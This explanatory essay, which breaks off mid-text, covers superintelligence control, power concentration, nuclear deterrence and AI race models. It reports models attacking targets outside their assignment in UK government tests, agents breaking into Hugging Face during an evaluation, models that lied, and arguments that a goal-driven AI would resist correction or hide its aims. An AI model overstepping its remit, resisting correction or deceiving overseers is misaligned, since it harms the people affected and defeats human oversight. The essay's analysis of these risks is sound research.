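# Who should control a superintelligent AI, and whether anyone could

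## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from physics and programming to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, the person, company, state or coalition whose instructions it followed (its holder) might gain more power than any government has had, perhaps enough to overpower every rival. People who take this prospect seriously disagree about who the holder should be. Some want a single well-guarded project. Others prefer several competitors who keep one another in check, a coalition of states, or control spread as widely as possible.

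All these proposals assume that a superintelligence would follow somebody's instructions. Some researchers deny this. If they are right, it matters little who is put in charge, because whoever was chosen could not control it.

Who should control a superintelligent AI and whether anyone could are separate questions that call for different evidence. Views about who should have control draw on political experience with monopolies, armies and constitutions, while views about whether control is possible draw mostly on how AI systems behave and how well their makers understand them. Someone can consistently distrust every candidate and also think that control is impossible. Much of the published writing nevertheless shifts from one question to the other.

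### Control, loss of control and alignment

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, uses "control" in a narrow engineering sense, to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook has less control than he seems to. A sense between these two is the most useful for discussing who should hold control. In this sense, control is the ability to understand, direct, correct and stop a system, including when it would otherwise act differently.

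When a system happens to do what its owner likes, he doesn't learn whether he could stop it if it did something else. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control. An overseer must be able to set and change goals. He needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. He needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which includes being able to intervene often enough. And the parts of his system must work toward roughly the same ends. A person in charge of something much faster and cleverer than himself could have a working off switch and still lack the capacity to control it, because the moment for pressing the switch would pass before he understood what was happening.

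Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. Chin and colleagues think this definition is too narrow. They argue that people can lose control of what they care about without any machine gaining it, and that AI well below superintelligence can cause this by disrupting the arrangements people depend on. They also argue that control is relative, because the same situation can leave one group in control and another without it. If one company firmly directed a superintelligence, the company would have control and nearly everybody else would have lost it. It is less confusing to call this power concentration and to keep "loss of control" for the case in which no human directs the machine. Power concentration means that very few people make the decisions that matter, without effective checks.

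An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its holder wants, whether or not that is good, so a tyrant could have an intent-aligned superintelligence. Control concerns what the holder can still do if the system tries to do something else. Either can exist without the other. A developer might keep a badly aligned system in check by confining it, while a well-aligned system might be impossible for anyone to stop if its aims changed.

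### A weapon and an agent

Much of the debate about superintelligence treats it like a weapon. A missile has no plans of its own and does nothing unless somebody launches it, so the politics of missiles is largely about who has them, who may order a launch and how the other side would respond.

Developers, however, are building agents. Song and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for instance by taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. Once started, such a system keeps working towards its goal unattended, and that goal may differ from the one its owner intended. It doesn't need feelings to do this. In Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good answered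 the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, in part by pointing out that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated. A homing missile is only partly autonomous, though, because people choose its target and when to launch it, and it controls only its own steering.

The blogger Scott Alexander stressed the distinction in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?*, complaining that people discussed who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave or something". Ordinary software, he argued, does what its programmers wrote, which is often not what they meant. Even after years of refinement by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally sent drivers over cliffs. Google can patch Maps, but a system more powerful than its makers could refuse a patch, and if it has goals it has a reason to, since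 the patch would stop it from reaching them. Alexander argued that people would likewise refuse to be corrected if aliens announced that they had created humanity and had meant people to eat their children, but had made a mistake.

This is an argument from analogy, and it works only if an AI would hold its goals firmly enough to defend them. Whether it would is one of the main points in dispute between those who think control is impossible and their critics. The comparison to a weapon also has some merit. If developers achieved intent alignment, a superintelligence would still work as an agent, but politically it would be close to a weapon, because its efforts would serve whoever held it. Talking about who holds a superintelligence therefore makes sense only if intent alignment is achieved, a condition that people who talk this way seldom state.

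### Three choices inside "centralised or distributed"

Proposals about who should control a superintelligent AI are usually labelled centralised or distributed. These labels conflate three separate choices: how many organisations build the most capable systems, who decides what those systems will and will not do, and who may use them.

Suppose one company builds the only superintelligence and sells access to anyone with a credit card. Development is then completely centralised, but people all over the world use the system for their own purposes. The company still makes the decisions, since it sets the rules on what the system refuses to do, can change them overnight and can cut off any customer. This arrangement may be acceptable to someone who fears that only the rich will benefit, but someone who fears a coup by the company's directors will find it hardly better than a secret laboratory,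 because the directors can withdraw any power the customers have.

The products of late 2026 show that who builds an AI, who makes decisions about it and who uses it are separate questions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model from the American developer Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Anthropic builds both versions and makes the decisions about them, but their users differ. If a developer publishes a model's parameters (open weights), anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. The developer then no longer controls who uses it or what it is allowed to do, though building such models may remain limited to the few who can afford it.

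The reverse is also possible, with many builders under one authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he leaned towards some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a hostile commentary that cites the interview, argues that when technology companies speak of democratising AI, they tend to mean cheaper access, or at best models that reflect their users' values. Anthropic once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out its model's principles, but the company alone decided what to do with their answers. On this account, the companies have let many people use AI while keeping the decisions about it to themselves. The commentary also objects that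 no public ever decided whether anyone should build such systems at all, an objection that no arrangement of builders, deciders and users answers.

Counting machines does not establish how many parties hold control. Good observed in 1962 that if several machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

### Four outcomes

The columns below count the holders, meaning those who decide, because who decides matters more for fears about power than the other two choices do. The rows show whether the holders have control.

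| | One holder | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | The holder rules everyone else, who have no means of resisting or of removing it. | Holders turn their systems on one another, or one malicious holder among many causes a catastrophe. |
| Not controlled | A single system pursues its own goals, and nothing of comparable power exists to stop it. | Many systems pursue their own goals, clash or combine, and people have less and less say. |

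In the bottom row, the "holder" built or bought the system but does not control it. A system could also change rows over time. Its holder might control it at first, then lose control as the system grew more capable or as the holder came to rely on it too much to switch it off.

Most political argument falls in the top row. In *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, Worstall quotes *The Guardian*'s claim that AI does not "have to escape human control" to give private firms the upper hand with government. He accepts the premise of vast new powers but draws the opposite conclusion, that private owners are the safer holders. He argues that they want money and may at some point have enough of it, whereas officials who like ruling people never tire of it. Worstall and *The Guardian* both assume that somebody will be in charge.

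People disagree about how the rows compare. Alexander thought any controlled outcome was so much better than an uncontrolled one that he would "cry tears of joy" if he learned that a villain had a usable level of control over the first superintelligence. That ranking follows if loss of control means extinction and tyranny means temporary bad government, but it is much less obvious if a superintelligence could make a tyranny permanent.

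### From Good's proviso to the founding of OpenAI

The worry that AI might take over is as old as the field. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in a passage collected in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The question of who should control the machines followed about a decade later. Good wrote in 1962 that sooner or later there should be only one of his "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. He added that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference and would presumably decide to join into one, a possible route to world government. He did not remark on the difference between the United Nations controlling a machine and the machines deciding for themselves how the world is governed.

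He came closer to it in his best-known paper, which dates from 1965 but appeared in a volume dated 1966. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo noted, people who quote the passage often leave out the proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The proviso is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the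 machine itself, so it would already have to be cooperative before anybody knew how to make it so.

Fifty years later, the fear of a single owner helped to launch OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion. Its announcement said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible (OpenAI, 2015). The launch-day wording, reproduced in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), was "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", the only word in the sentence to suggest that wide distribution might be dangerous. Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that there were two schools of thought, many AIs or a small number, and that many was probably good. When Levy asked whether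 this would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. If a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, he said, nothing could counteract it.

In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Alexander replied to this interview by replacing Dr. Evil with two developers. Dr. Good tests his system until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, he loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral, or anyone else willing to skip the tests, can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

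By Alexander's own account, whether this objection is decisive depends on how fast AI would pass from subhuman to superhuman and how hard it would be to control, and nobody knew either. If progress is slow and control is easy, many roughly equal AIs will exist, the danger lies in who owns them, and openness helps. If progress is fast and control is hard, openness gives everybody an unfinished design. He also considered fast progress with a machine that stays obedient. The villain is the problem in that case, but that is a poor reason to give him the research. Openness therefore helps only in the first case, and Alexander doubted that it was worth much even there, since governments had restrained monopolists before and the United States had not come to rule the world during its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons. This doubt is the weaker half of his essay, because it relies on a government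 strong enough to discipline the owner of the most powerful technology in existence, and it offers little reassurance if the government is the owner.

In November 2026, the argument over who should control a superintelligent AI expanded to include the AI itself. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a debate over whether people should willingly step aside. Her sources, as summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. He wrote, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, that the case against autocracy "applies word for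 word against governance by AI". Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, also rejected any "handover" of society, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Amodei distinguished between AI that governs people and AI that does a particular job unaided, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Chin and colleagues similarly write that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A society that delegates a decision keeps control only if it can take the decision back, even if it delegated willingly.

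At the end of 2026, a few companies hold the most capable AI systems, and none is more than months ahead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's best model and 164 for Anthropic's on an index of general capability kept by the research institute Epoch AI. By 26 November, the best public models of both companies scored about 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The earlier gap between the two companies was therefore much smaller than the gain from one round of releases. Parekh adds that OpenAI has a stronger, unreleased model. The best Chinese models trailed by about 40 points in a ranking by blind user votes that ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported in mid-November. Under the standard formula for such ratings,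 users would still prefer the trailing model about 44 times in 100. None of the public models is a superintelligence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's office. The companies largely make the decisions about these systems. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the accord that their executives signed at the White House on 29 September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

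## Would a superintelligence give its holder decisive power?

The choice of who holds a superintelligence is urgent only if the holder could impose its will on everyone else. If a superintelligence only made a country richer and its army better, other countries could live with that, as they have with unequal powers before, and there would be time to correct a bad choice. People who find the choice urgent usually assume that the holder would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for advantages that would let their owner "achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, recalls.

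A large advantage can fall well short of being decisive in Bostrom's sense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the nuclear balance intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns it and leaves rivals at the owner's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper that argues against racing, sets out two conditions that must both hold for a superintelligence to give its holder decisive power. First, the holder's military capability must grow so fast that rivals can neither match it nor interfere in time. If it grew gradually, they could keep up with projects of their own, or use threats or force to stop the leader. Second, the holder must be able to defeat nuclear retaliation, since a state that can still destroy its attacker's cities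 has not been conquered. A superintelligence that met only one condition would still make its holder formidable.

### How a short lead could grow

The best-known claim that superintelligence would be decisive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he wrote that those who have it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't." He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when, by his estimate, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks in the 100-hour ground war, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

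No country is 20 years ahead in AI, so the argument depends on a small lead growing. Suppose two developers progress at the same pace, one of them three months ahead. The leader's AI becomes good enough to do AI research, and from then on the leader's research runs ten times faster. The follower, still at the old pace, needs three months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes 3 × 10 = 30 months of progress, measured at the old pace, so its three-month lead has become a thirty-month one. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes this mechanism to explain why today's leading companies may not stay close to each other.

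The thirty months measure a gap in capability. In calendar time the leader is only three months ahead, because the follower's research now speeds up too and can cover the same ground in three months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower six months behind, therefore distinguishes the capability gap from the calendar lag. Unless the leader uses those three months to stop the follower, the follower will reach the leader's current capability. The leader therefore has to turn its advances into something irreversible within about three months.

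Leaks would shrink the gap. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the spread of knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. If that fraction were a tenth in the example above, the follower would reach the threshold after about a month and a half, and the gap would then be about fifteen months instead of thirty. A thief who copied the leader's whole system would close the gap at once.

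Thirty months is also only about a tenth of the lead in the Gulf War. If research ran ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30, and Aschenbrenner does mostly write about leads of a year or more. For a three-month lead to equal that much, research would have to run 80 to 120 times faster. He still thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. This is possible, but research would have to speed up far more than tenfold, and progress in AI would have to turn into weapons just as quickly.

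Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the leader's advantage would grow large enough to be decisive. Being one step ahead in capability might not let the leader dominate its rivals, and it might need to be at level 30 while everyone else is at level 15. Computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier may get harder while catching up stays easy, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. They concede that self-improving algorithms might escape these diminishing returns, though nobody knows whether they would. They add that a fast intelligence explosion makes it more likely that no human controls the resulting AI, in which case no human would hold the advantage.

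### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that capability turns into power this quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. They argue that people and institutions limit how fast adoption happens, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

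They also expect AI to have little advantage over trained people at some tasks that matter for power, such as forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The claim about persuasion now looks weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Donating money is not quite acting against one's interests in the sense of the original claim, but AI's advantage was large.

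Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe made a related argument about armies in *Engines of Power* (2023), based on the history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, states are unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit their production.

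These accounts disagree about how much a three-month lead would matter. If Aschenbrenner is right, the lead can grow until nobody can catch up. If Ding and Dafoe are right, it matters little compared with the years a country needs to spread AI through its industry and armed forces, and the country that does this best may not be the one that built the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that the lead would show up in test scores long before it changed who could coerce whom.

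Someone who thinks a superintelligence would give its holder decisive power can reply that it would do much of the work of adoption itself, including designing the factories. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply rapidly, though he admits that many frictions could slow things down. The argument from slow diffusion is much more persuasive for armies and industry, where somebody has to train soldiers and pour concrete, than for anything a developer can do from its own data centre, such as breaking into computer networks.

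### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying every enemy weapon at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shooting down the surviving missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed these possibilities in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They think deterrence will probably hold unless AI advances extremely fast.

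Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, perhaps with help from underwater drones. But the hunters would have to search tens of millions of square miles, the defender could play recordings of submarines as decoys, and a single boat that escaped might carry 200 warheads.

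The lorries that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles are more exposed, because AI is well suited to finding a known vehicle in large numbers of satellite images. But the countermeasures are cheap and simple. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster, all without advanced AI.

Winter-Levy is least certain about command systems, because AI is already changing hacking. The American system has more than 150 parts, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and nuclear states run separate networks on different frequencies and software. An attacker cannot rehearse on the real networks, because the intrusion might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built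 a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear deterrence has held more because countering nuclear weapons is expensive than because it is physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the country leading in AI might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. He thinks that by the mid-2030s the leader could afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any surviving missiles.

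The figures do not quite support this. The illustration depends on costs falling a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, after which an interceptor would cost as much as a missile. Decoys cost much less than interceptors. Research and administration make up between half and seven-tenths of spending at the two launch companies whose accounts he uses, so eliminating both would cut costs only two- or threefold. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from manufacturing. He gives some reason to expect savings there, since testing and design account for much of the price of parts made in small numbers, but the tenfold figure remains a guess.

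Rivals would also see such projects coming, since they can count satellites and interceptors as they go up, and could respond. But Winter-Levy points out that they might never notice if a state suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already collects. This is more worrying because it could take away a rival's deterrent without warning. He and Lalwani accept that a fast enough advance could briefly give a state a dangerous advantage, though political and institutional caution would probably still slow any attempt to use it.

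AI could also help the side that is hiding. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list a "fog of war machine", which would generate elaborate deceptions, among the ways AI might upset the military balance. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND analyst Edward Geist uses the same phrase but concludes that better deception would keep weapons hidden and preserve deterrence.

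How much of a nuclear arsenal an attacker must destroy for a strike to succeed is partly a political judgement. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 per cent would be no victory, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long put more weight on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A holder who shared that view might be more willing to launch an imperfect strike than the theorists expect.

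Some writers think that such assessments underrate how strange a superintelligence would be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attempts. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to rule out a disarming strike, but it doesn't show how likely one is. Deterrence protects states only from one another, so a holder who wanted to seize power at home might need much less than the ability to disarm a nuclear power.

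### What the systems of 2026 can do

Cyberattack is the use in which existing AI comes closest to being a weapon. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of danger in its safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only that February. It limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

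The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because nobody had asked for these attacks, the figures reflect both the model's ability and its inclination to attack, and they do not show how often an attack that somebody ordered would succeed. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

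The holder of a superintelligence could do great harm but would not overpower a nuclear state. Breaking into a company is much easier than silencing every part of a command network at once, without a rehearsal. Pimpale, who thinks deterrence is in danger, still considers it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, and expects AI-discovered flaws to confuse or delay them instead. Defenders have similar tools, and Cotra notes that software developers already rely on AI to find and fix weaknesses quickly enough. A fast-growing lead would end this balance, because it depends on both sides having comparable systems.

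### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Aschenbrenner writes that the military advantage from superintelligence is "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing depends on this likeness, because racing makes sense only if a single development would shift the balance of power at once. But superintelligence and nuclear weapons are rather different in several ways.

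AI is much easier to copy than a nuclear bomb, because somebody who steals a model's parameters can run as many copies as he has chips for. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced chips to uranium, because both are scarce and states can guard them. The comparison is useful for now, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary.

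Civilian use is also harder to separate from military use with AI than with nuclear technology. Reactors and warheads both need uranium, but warheads have no commercial use. GPT-6 Astra is both a commercial product and the model that OpenAI considers critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but the products of 2026 offer little evidence for this.

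AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles. Rendall and colleagues observe that the measurements are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments might go to war, each believing it was ahead. Hiroshima showed everyone what the atomic bomb could do, but the owner of a superintelligence might have to use its advantage to prove it, which would make the advantage less useful as a threat.

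A missile that is already built takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. A superintelligence could act that quickly only where software alone was enough. Otherwise, its holder would first have to design, build and deploy weapons, and rivals could act in the meantime.

Alexander pointed out that the atomic bomb did not let the United States, its first owner, rule the world. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint in those years partly to public opinion and a wish to avoid another war. He adds that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still can't make it give way on what it cares about most. Mateusz draws a similar lesson from the failed American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These examples show that governing a hostile country takes more than superior force. They are less reassuring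 about a holder who cared little about casualties or only wanted to disable a rival.

Governments may act before anybody knows whether the advantage would be decisive. A commentary from LawAI argues that if advanced AI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of a race will not "rule the world". If it doesn't, the commentary says, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back. Pimpale expects some of this to begin years before the satellites and interceptors are ready, because states that merely believed their deterrent was weakening would have reason to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and target their rivals' chip supply.

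## Would a single project reduce racing and theft?

The two main safety arguments for merging rival developers concern racing and theft. If companies and governments take great risks to avoid coming second, having fewer competitors could reduce those risks, because a developer without rivals has time to be careful. One well-guarded project may also be harder to steal from than several, which matters because anyone who copied a superintelligence would have it too.

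### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the first argument into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

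A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can match a fully careful team of the highest capability by dropping every precaution. If µ is 5, doing so closes only a fifth of the gap between them.

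In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

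With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, safety settles at one half and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. A team that cut its safety by a further 0.01 would gain 0.01 × 0.5 from the better chance of winning and lose 0.01 × 0.5 from the greater danger, so it has no reason to cut further. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so the added danger from cutting its own safety seldom takes effect, but the cut improves its chance of winning by as much as before. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

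More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

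When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it chooses less safety when its lead is small. A close race is therefore dangerous even if everybody knows who will win. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader then chooses a safety of only 0.2. If it chose more, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of success. With the leader at 0.2, the runner-up could overtake it only by giving up all safety, which would guarantee a disaster.

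When teams know only their own capability, weak teams gamble. Adding teams can then lower the risk if capability matters a great deal, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. In the other two cases, extra teams never lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They also recommend building trust and sharing technology, which would lower enmity.

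### What the model leaves out

The formulas apply only when there is at least one rival, so they give no figure for a single project. The model's premises do imply that a lone team would take every precaution, since it would win regardless. But another premise is that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful project with no rivals could still fail.

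The paper acknowledges several simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, teams know capabilities either exactly or not at all, and they go straight to their final choices without reacting to one another along the way. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. The discussion also raised the possibility that an AI might need some safety to work in the real world at all, in which case caution would not always slow a team down. The model also stops once the first AI exists, so slower teams cannot later cause a disaster or help prevent one.

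Taken literally, the model fits the companies of late 2026 badly. It predicts that a leading company takes no precautions at all when it has no lead over its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on public tests, yet OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. Public scores may be a poor measure of who would win the race, and restricting a product is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down research. Still, the model is more useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous than for estimating how dangerous any real race is.

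### One Western project, with China still racing

Merging American companies would not remove every rival. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if China stayed in the race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across cognitive tasks, the stage before superintelligence. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean merging all Western projects, or closing all but the leading one, so that only one project does pre-training, the first large stage of building a model. They use "Western" to mean more or less American, because they see no plausible developers of AGI outside the United States and China.

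A merger would end racing among Western firms, apart from rivalry between teams inside the project. The benefit depends on what the firms would otherwise do. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could restrain the race, and firms might also compete to be safer, in a "race to the top". A firm has reason to look for faults in its competitors' systems and to publish safety research that makes it look responsible. It also has reason to build a safer product, as long as customers want one and can tell the difference.

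The last condition is demanding. On LessWrong, where Davidson and Hadshar also posted the analysis, a critic said that no such race had appeared in the previous year, and that little of the safety research companies had published applied directly to their products. The critic later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against his view, but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default. Customers can notice everyday lying, but a model that hid its real aims would behave well in ordinary use, so they would have no reason to avoid it.

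How much the United States and China race depends largely on the size of the American lead. With a longer lead, America could spend more time on safety and still finish first, so speeding up now might reduce racing later. Combining all Western computing power would probably lengthen the lead if nothing else changed. But China might combine its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold America back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Two Forethought researchers who analyzed the question are unsure of the overall effect, but their best guess is that racing with China would intensify.

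They also worry that America might not use its lead to pause. The most valuable time to do so would be between human-level and superintelligent AI, but a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to stop, even when well ahead. Several commenters objected that one project is easier to stop than many, because fewer people would have to agree and researchers who saw a warning sign could investigate it without a domestic rival overtaking them. A merger could therefore make a pause easier to carry out but harder to decide on. One commenter noted that a government might merge the companies to make AI safe, and stopping would then fit the project's purpose. One of the two authors replied that this motive was much less likely than beating China.

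### Whether a merged project would be slower

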